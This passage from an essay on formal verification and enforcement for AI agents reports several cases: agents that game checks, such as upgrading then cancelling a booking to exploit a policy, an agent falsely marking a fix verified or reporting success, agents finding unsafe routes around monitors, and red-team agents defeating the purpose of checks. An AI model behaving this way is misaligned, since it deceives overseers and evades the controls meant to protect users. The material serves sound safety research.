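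Wang and colleagues check the assumption after each run by testing whether every step's postcondition held. The 12 workflows in their main experiments contain 1,460 conditions. Lean or another program can test 1,302 of them, such as whether a file exists. A language model judges the other 158, such as whether there is enough evidence that a fix is complete, and may be wrong. In one run, the check traced a failure to a step that had marked a fix as verified while tests were still failing. Checking a finished run can show that the assumption was broken, but can't establish that it will hold in the next run.

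The annotations were mostly accurate. Wang and colleagues found 36 errors among them, and correcting these changed no verdict on any workflow.

Workflows that passed the check performed better than those that failed it. On 50 hard programming tasks, they solved 58.3% on average across five models, compared with 43.5%. On 100 questions about research papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%. Each group contained only three workflows per benchmark, and those that passed may have been better in other ways too. A repair experiment is more convincing. Wang and colleagues took a programming workflow that had failed the check and made its steps share a conversation. The share of tasks solved rose from 52% to 62% with GPT-5.2 and from 48% to 60% with GLM-5.

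### Harm built from permitted calls

Deterministic enforcement is useful because its guarantee, like that of any demonic proof, doesn't depend on why the model chose a call. If every refund passes through a correct monitor, no unidentified customer gets a refund. Putting the policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee this, as the forbidden retail tasks showed.

The main objection is that a monitor checks calls rather than outcomes, and a series of permitted calls can still cause harm. He and colleagues recorded a mild example. The airline policy in their example allows customers to cancel business-class bookings, so an agent without enforcement upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it. The run received full marks on the benchmark. Soteria's monitor would have stopped it, but only because the agent had skipped the check for flights already flown. The published cancellation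 rules require that check and an earlier lookup that shows business class. An agent could satisfy them by upgrading the booking, looking it up again and running the check.

Tools may also do more than their declarations state. In one of Shivakumar and colleagues' tests, a batch tool's declaration omitted some of its effects, and the monitor allowed an unauthorized deletion. Rules about tool calls also don't cover false statements in the agent's messages to the customer.

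Once someone has noticed a harmful combination of calls, a rule about traces can forbid it, for instance "no cancellation after an upgrade in the same session". A check on single calls couldn't do this. Designers can also deny every call that the policy doesn't list, as Agenra does, which leaves fewer calls to combine. Agenra can also search for bad combinations before deployment. It runs the monitor's own functions on every sequence of calls up to a chosen length, using a finite list of possible tool results, and a Lean proof shows that the search misses nothing within that model.

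Someone still has to specify which outcomes enforcement should prevent. In the report example, a rule required the text to come from the tool that removes private fields, but no rule restricted that tool's input. The agent could therefore send Alice a cleaned version of the wrong document. One more rule prevents this while still allowing all six legitimate orders of the calls. Shivakumar and colleagues concede that enforcement cannot infer such a requirement from the user's intent.

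The reply seems convincing for work like refunds and bookings, where the agent has few tools and one can define most harmful outcomes in terms of database records. It is much weaker for an agent with a command line, because the trace records only the text of each command, which may reveal little about what the command does.

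## What a proof says about the deployed system

A theorem about a control loop describes a mathematical model, so we need further premises to reach a conclusion about a real car or agent. Suppose we describe real and modelled runs with the same variables, such as the gap and the speed. *Real* is the set of runs that the deployed system can produce, *Model* the set that the model allows, *Spec* the set that satisfies the formula, and *Wanted* the set that the system's users would accept. The argument is then

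$$\text{Real} \subseteq \text{Model} \subseteq \text{Spec} \subseteq \text{Wanted}.$$

The middle inclusion is the theorem, and we rely on a proof checker to verify it. The last inclusion holds if the specification expresses what people want. The first requires the most assumptions: the model must contain every relevant behaviour of the plant, the sensors must report the state accurately, the running code must match the verified model, and the operating system and hardware must work. The vacuous proofs in differential dynamic logic failed at this inclusion because the model excluded runs that a real car can take.

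A better proof does not help if one of the other premises is weak. If each of five premises has a 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false may be as high as 10%. A false premise may not cause an accident, but the guarantee no longer holds.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers. The researchers read the code, tested it under simulated network and disk faults, and found 16 bugs:

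| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A Verdi server crashed when a client's request arrived in pieces |
| Specification | 2 | A test in Chapar checked a condition that was always true at that point |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, the algorithms that keep the copies consistent. They found none, although such errors are common even in mature unverified systems, so the proofs seem to have worked for the part they covered. But nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang, and Verdi and Chapar had only attempted to prove safety properties, which don't require a server to keep running.

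The sample is small, and all three systems are research prototypes. Fonseca and colleagues also did not examine the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifiers, so their study provides no evidence that those parts are sound.

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports a similar pattern for a compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof. None of the known bugs were in the verified parts, and most were in the last step, which prints the assembly instructions.

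### The specification

IronFleet's server carried out each request exactly once by checking for repeats, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the check by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. The counter could then rise by 2 if a client resent "add 1" because the reply got lost. IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but did not consider it a bug, because they understood the required property differently. That disagreement is about what belongs in *Wanted*, so no proof can settle it.

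Even precise mathematical standards leave room for mistakes. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries with verified parts. Four were in specification or proof code, including a wrong constant for decompressing data. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) discusses one of those libraries, libcrux, and HACL\*, an older library that some of the same developers work on. HACL\* had two bugs in its high-level specifications in nine years of use. Bhargavan wrote in February that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code, but Kobeissi's list dates from a revision in June.

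Language models could write specifications from ordinary descriptions, but they often get the meaning wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies of language-model agents. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. The survey also cites a study of agents that handle transactions. Enforcement stopped 94% of their unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, and in most settings fewer than one task in twenty ended both safely and correctly. Seven of the survey's nine main conclusions have its lowest certainty rating, so later studies may find quite different numbers.

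One way to test a specification is to break the program deliberately and run the proof again. If the broken program still passes, the specification does not require whatever was broken. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that does this with random changes. It needed between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average, depending on the function, to disable the detection of repeated requests without failing verification. They also proved that IronFleet's specification allows a single operation to change a counter to any value, which nobody would want.

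Measuring which lines a verification run covers is less reliable. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) found specification errors in verified code from Amazon Web Services, although the original method included coverage measurements and code review. Some had gone unnoticed for years. None of these techniques can find a requirement that nobody has thought of.

### The plant model

For a server, the plant includes the network. Chapar's algorithms assumed that the network was reliable, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that may lose or duplicate messages. In one test, client A stored "NA" under a key and then replaced it with "Request". Client B read "Request" and stored "Reply" under another key. The network then delivered A's first message a second time, and the server restored "NA". Client C could therefore see the reply but not the request that caused it, the kind of inconsistency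 the proof was meant to exclude. A lost message could permanently hide an update from a server's clients.

Here the theorem was correct, but it assumed a network that behaved differently from the real one. Engineers can look for such errors by testing the assumptions instead of the proved code. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that reorders and duplicates messages, interrupts disk writes and makes system calls fail. It detected 13 of the 16 bugs but missed a crash caused by a lack of stack memory, which the proof had not modelled either.

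The model of a physical plant is harder to test because nobody can reproduce every combination of road, tyres and weather. The safety margins and model monitors described earlier help, but a margin requires a larger gap and a monitor may react too late. The model may always be missing some behaviour that has not happened yet.

### The sensors

For a software agent, the "sensor" is the code that reads files and results. Bhardwaj and colleagues nearly published a false result because this code read the wrong directory. They were comparing four agent programs, and one failed every task while the others succeeded on the first attempt. The failing program had written its work to a separate directory and reported success, so the checks correctly found no changes in the directory they read. The program also lacked permission to write files, which caused some of its attempts to fail silently.

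A measurement is also unreliable if the thing being measured supplies the answer. Bhardwaj and colleagues' harness required every passing verdict to include a written reason. It checked whether the reason was empty by calling a function that belonged to the reason. A specially made empty text object could therefore pass if its own version of the function returned "looks-fine". The fix was to call the programming language's standard function instead.

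Likewise, in a car, the shield should get the gap from a source that the learned component cannot influence. A second sensor helps if it fails independently of the first, but fog may affect both. If the proof includes a margin for sensor error, the guarantee depends on the assumed limit on that error, which comes from measurements.

### The running code

Bhardwaj and colleagues also proved that anyone could detect certain changes to their harness's log if each entry contained a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before. For four releases, however, the software did not write these fingerprints, so the theorem, though correct, did not apply to the logs from those releases.

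More often, the verified code exists but the program around it is wrong. Nine of the 13 vulnerabilities in Kobeissi's list were in unverified code. One of them, a byte-order error, caused real decryption failures in the encryption system of the messaging app Signal. The translation from source code to the prover's language can also be wrong. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines hax, a tool that converts Rust programs in 35 phases before a prover checks them, and describes several kinds of difference between the original program and the verified version.

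One remedy is *trace validation*, in which engineers record what the running program does and check that the formal specification allows each recorded step. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) describes this for a system that was already in use. Trace validation, other checks and ordinary tests together uncovered serious safety and liveness bugs in the protocol that keeps the system's servers in agreement. The developers fixed the bugs before any affected users.

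Trace validation covers only the recorded runs. Proofs about the deployed functions, like those for Agenra's core, leave a smaller gap between the proof and the running system, but they still depend on the compiler and on the unverified code that calls these functions. Any change to the code may also invalidate the proofs, so Bhargavan's team reruns them before accepting the change.

### The platform and the proof checker

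IronFleet's build tool looked for the verifier's error count in its output. If the prover crashed, the verifier reported zero errors and then printed a second message about the crash, but the tool stopped reading after the first. The published package contained a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which made the prover crash. As a result, the tool accepted any program, including one that asserted "false", and built it without a warning.

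A simple precaution is to regularly give the tools a false claim and confirm that they reject it. Any unexpected output should also count as a failure. *QED at Large* (2020) describes attempts to make the trusted checker as small as possible, and projects that use one proof assistant to verify the foundations of another.

These efforts make an error in the checker's core unlikely, and the study of CompCert found no bug caused by one. But a proof assistant can't show that the processor works or that memory keeps its contents. Some network verifiers also compute their bounds with floating-point numbers, so we have to trust their rounding too.

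### How good are the checks?

For most agent tasks, the only precise specification is a checking program, such as a gate in Bhardwaj and colleagues' harness. Their proofs show that a run can't finish as "done" without passing the gate, but not that only good work passes.

They therefore tested the gates in their own catalogue of 69 agent tasks. They took work that a gate had accepted, damaged it, and ran the gate again. They decided whether each change was harmful before rerunning the gate. Some changes were mechanical, such as emptying a file. Others came from five AI agents that read the task description but not the gate's code, and tried to satisfy the wording while defeating the purpose.

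The tests exposed 47 defects in gates that had already passed review. In 34 cases a gate accepted bad work, in 2 it rejected good work, and in 11 it recorded a rejection as an inability to judge. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe all 47 as checks that pass when the thing to be checked is absent, but the last two groups don't fit that description.

Two of the defects show how an absence can lead to a pass:

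- An accounting gate required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An agent could meet both conditions by deleting all the transactions. The agent's instructions forbade this, but the gate did not check it.
- A gate for invented legal citations took its search pattern from a list of known law reports. It didn't recognise a citation to any other publication as a citation, so it found nothing to reject.

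After repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged results. If these were a random sample, the true rate of accepting damaged results would be below 1.8% with 95% confidence. But many of the same alterations had been used to guide the repairs, so the result mainly shows that this set of alterations exposes no further defects.

Bhardwaj and colleagues then tested the unchanged gates on a new kind of damage, which kept a file's structure but removed its content, as in a contract with all its headings and no text beneath them. The gates accepted 14 of 60 such files (23.3%). Three of the 14 acceptances came from gates with a flaw that the team had already repaired in a fourth gate.

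Neither rate predicts how often the gate will accept a real agent's bad work, because that depends on the mistakes agents make. The rate also matters more in a loop, where the gate may judge several bad attempts. If ten different bad attempts each had an independent 23.3% chance of acceptance, the gate would accept at least one with probability 93%. Even at 1.8%, the probability would be 17%.

Adding a second check helps if the loop requires both checks to pass. False acceptances then can't increase, even if the second check is a language model that an attacker has manipulated into approving everything. False rejections may increase, though.

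Bhardwaj and colleagues measured their own system, wrote the gates and most of the tests, and decided which results counted. The gates first accepted 21 of the 67 newly damaged files, or 31%. The team then concluded that seven of those files were not defective. Their reasons are sensible, and they published the decisions, but nobody independent has repeated the measurement. An audit by two commercial coding agents also found three errors, including the empty reason, that these tests could not have produced, because the tests alter an agent's work and the errors were in the harness's own code and tests.

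### When a check can't answer

A check can fail to answer, just as a learned component can. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore use three verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | What the loop does |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The gate read the work, and it meets the condition | Finishes |
| Reject | The work does not meet the condition, or is missing or unreadable where the condition needs it | Lets the agent try again |
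| Unable to judge | Someone called the gate incorrectly, or one of the gate's own files is missing or unreadable | Stops with an error |

When a gate can't read a file, its verdict depends on who is responsible for that file. If the agent was supposed to write it, the verdict should be "reject", because the agent can fix it. If the file contains the gate's reference data, another attempt is pointless. The error looks the same in both cases, but the task's author has already specified who is responsible in a list of files that the agent must not change.

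Before this rule, 24 gates returned "unable to judge" when an agent's file was empty or malformed. That result stopped runs that the agent could have repaired. It also removed 84 of 233 altered files from the measurement, so the measured error rate of zero covered only the other 149.

The paper proves that exactly one of the three verdicts applies to any result, but it assumes that the gate always finishes and follows the rule. A gate that hangs returns no verdict, and one that crashes from its own bug fits none of the three definitions. The harness should treat both as "unable to judge", since it must never count them as a pass and the agent can't repair the gate.

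### What impossibility results rule out

Some critics argue that mathematics rules out proofs of AI safety. *The Verification Gap*, for example, cites Rice's theorem as evidence that universal verification of general-purpose AI is impossible. The theorem extends the earlier argument about programs that may never return. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

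A particular program can still have a proof. A designer can choose a program that is easy to analyse, and a verifier can reject every program it can't prove safe, including some that are safe. The seL4 operating-system kernel, for example, was built to be verified. According to *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015), it has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler. Its developers found 160 bugs in the C code, 16 through testing and 144 during verification. No algorithm can decide for every workflow with resets whether it completes properly, but Bhardwaj and colleagues proved a limit on attempts by allowing only a fixed number of repairs.

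Results about computational difficulty have the same limitation. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* states that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case. Checking a ReLU network is also NP-complete, yet verifiers solve many useful cases.

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof about one particular large language model. Such a proof is difficult because the model is large, has no formal specification, and has weights that nobody designed to be easy to verify.

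### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

The name "guaranteed safe AI" comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and others. Their programme has three parts: a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in that model. In the notation above, these are *Model*, *Spec* and a tool for proving the inclusion between them.

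Supporters of the programme argue that a capable AI system that wants to cause harm, or a person using one, can search for a case that no test covered, whereas a proof covers every attack the model allows. Steve Omohundro and others propose that the network submit each plan with a proof that the plan is safe, and that a small, trusted program check the proof. Like a shield, this check works however the network arrived at its plan, so nobody has to analyse a large network's weights, which they accept is impractical. The proofs may also become easier to produce as AI systems improve at mathematics.

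The main objection is that a proof relies on a model of the world, which may not match reality. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and that even with such rules, it would be very difficult to get accurate enough data about the world. Dickson adds that engineers have known about these practical limits for decades. Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the programme moves the problem instead of solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model is accurate. He would rather spend the time identifying specific threats directly.

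In a reply posted under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agrees with most of Dickson's specific points. He also accepts that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence that they are hard to apply. But he expects much stronger adversaries and much better mathematical tools within a decade, so he thinks past practice is a poor guide.

Moving the problem can still be useful if the new problem is smaller. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were mostly in interface code of a few hundred lines, which is much easier to inspect than a whole system. A world model can also be inaccurate as long as it includes everything that can really happen, so a range of braking rates is enough for the car.

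This answer doesn't work as well for people and societies. Suppose an AI system writes a report, and the specification requires that the report harm nobody. If the model allows readers to do anything, some reader may misuse any report, so no report passes. If the model excludes certain reactions, someone has to justify excluding them. A wide model is easy to defend but may leave nothing that can be proved, as with the agent that could output any command.

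Results so far support a narrower form of the programme. Several systems described earlier, such as VerSAILLE and Soteria, combine a model, a specification and a verifier, whether or not they were intended as part of the programme. They work for car-following and flight bookings, where the rules are short and someone can write them down. For language-model agents in general, Dantas and colleagues' survey found no system that gives formal safety guarantees for whole tasks.

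Both sides accept that a proof holds only relative to its model and specification, but they disagree about how much of the danger engineers can model. Omohundro, for example, proposes that a DNA synthesis machine should accept only sequences that a trusted authority has digitally signed, and should delete its keys if someone tampers with it. Engineers could plausibly prove that the machine's software never starts on an unsigned sequence, because that is a claim about a small program. The claim that the tamper sensor always works is about a physical device, so it has to rest on measurements and a model of possible attacks. Proving that the machine never makes anything harmful would also require a model of biology. Under the signature scheme, whoever approves the sequences judges what is harmful, and the proof can't show that they are right.
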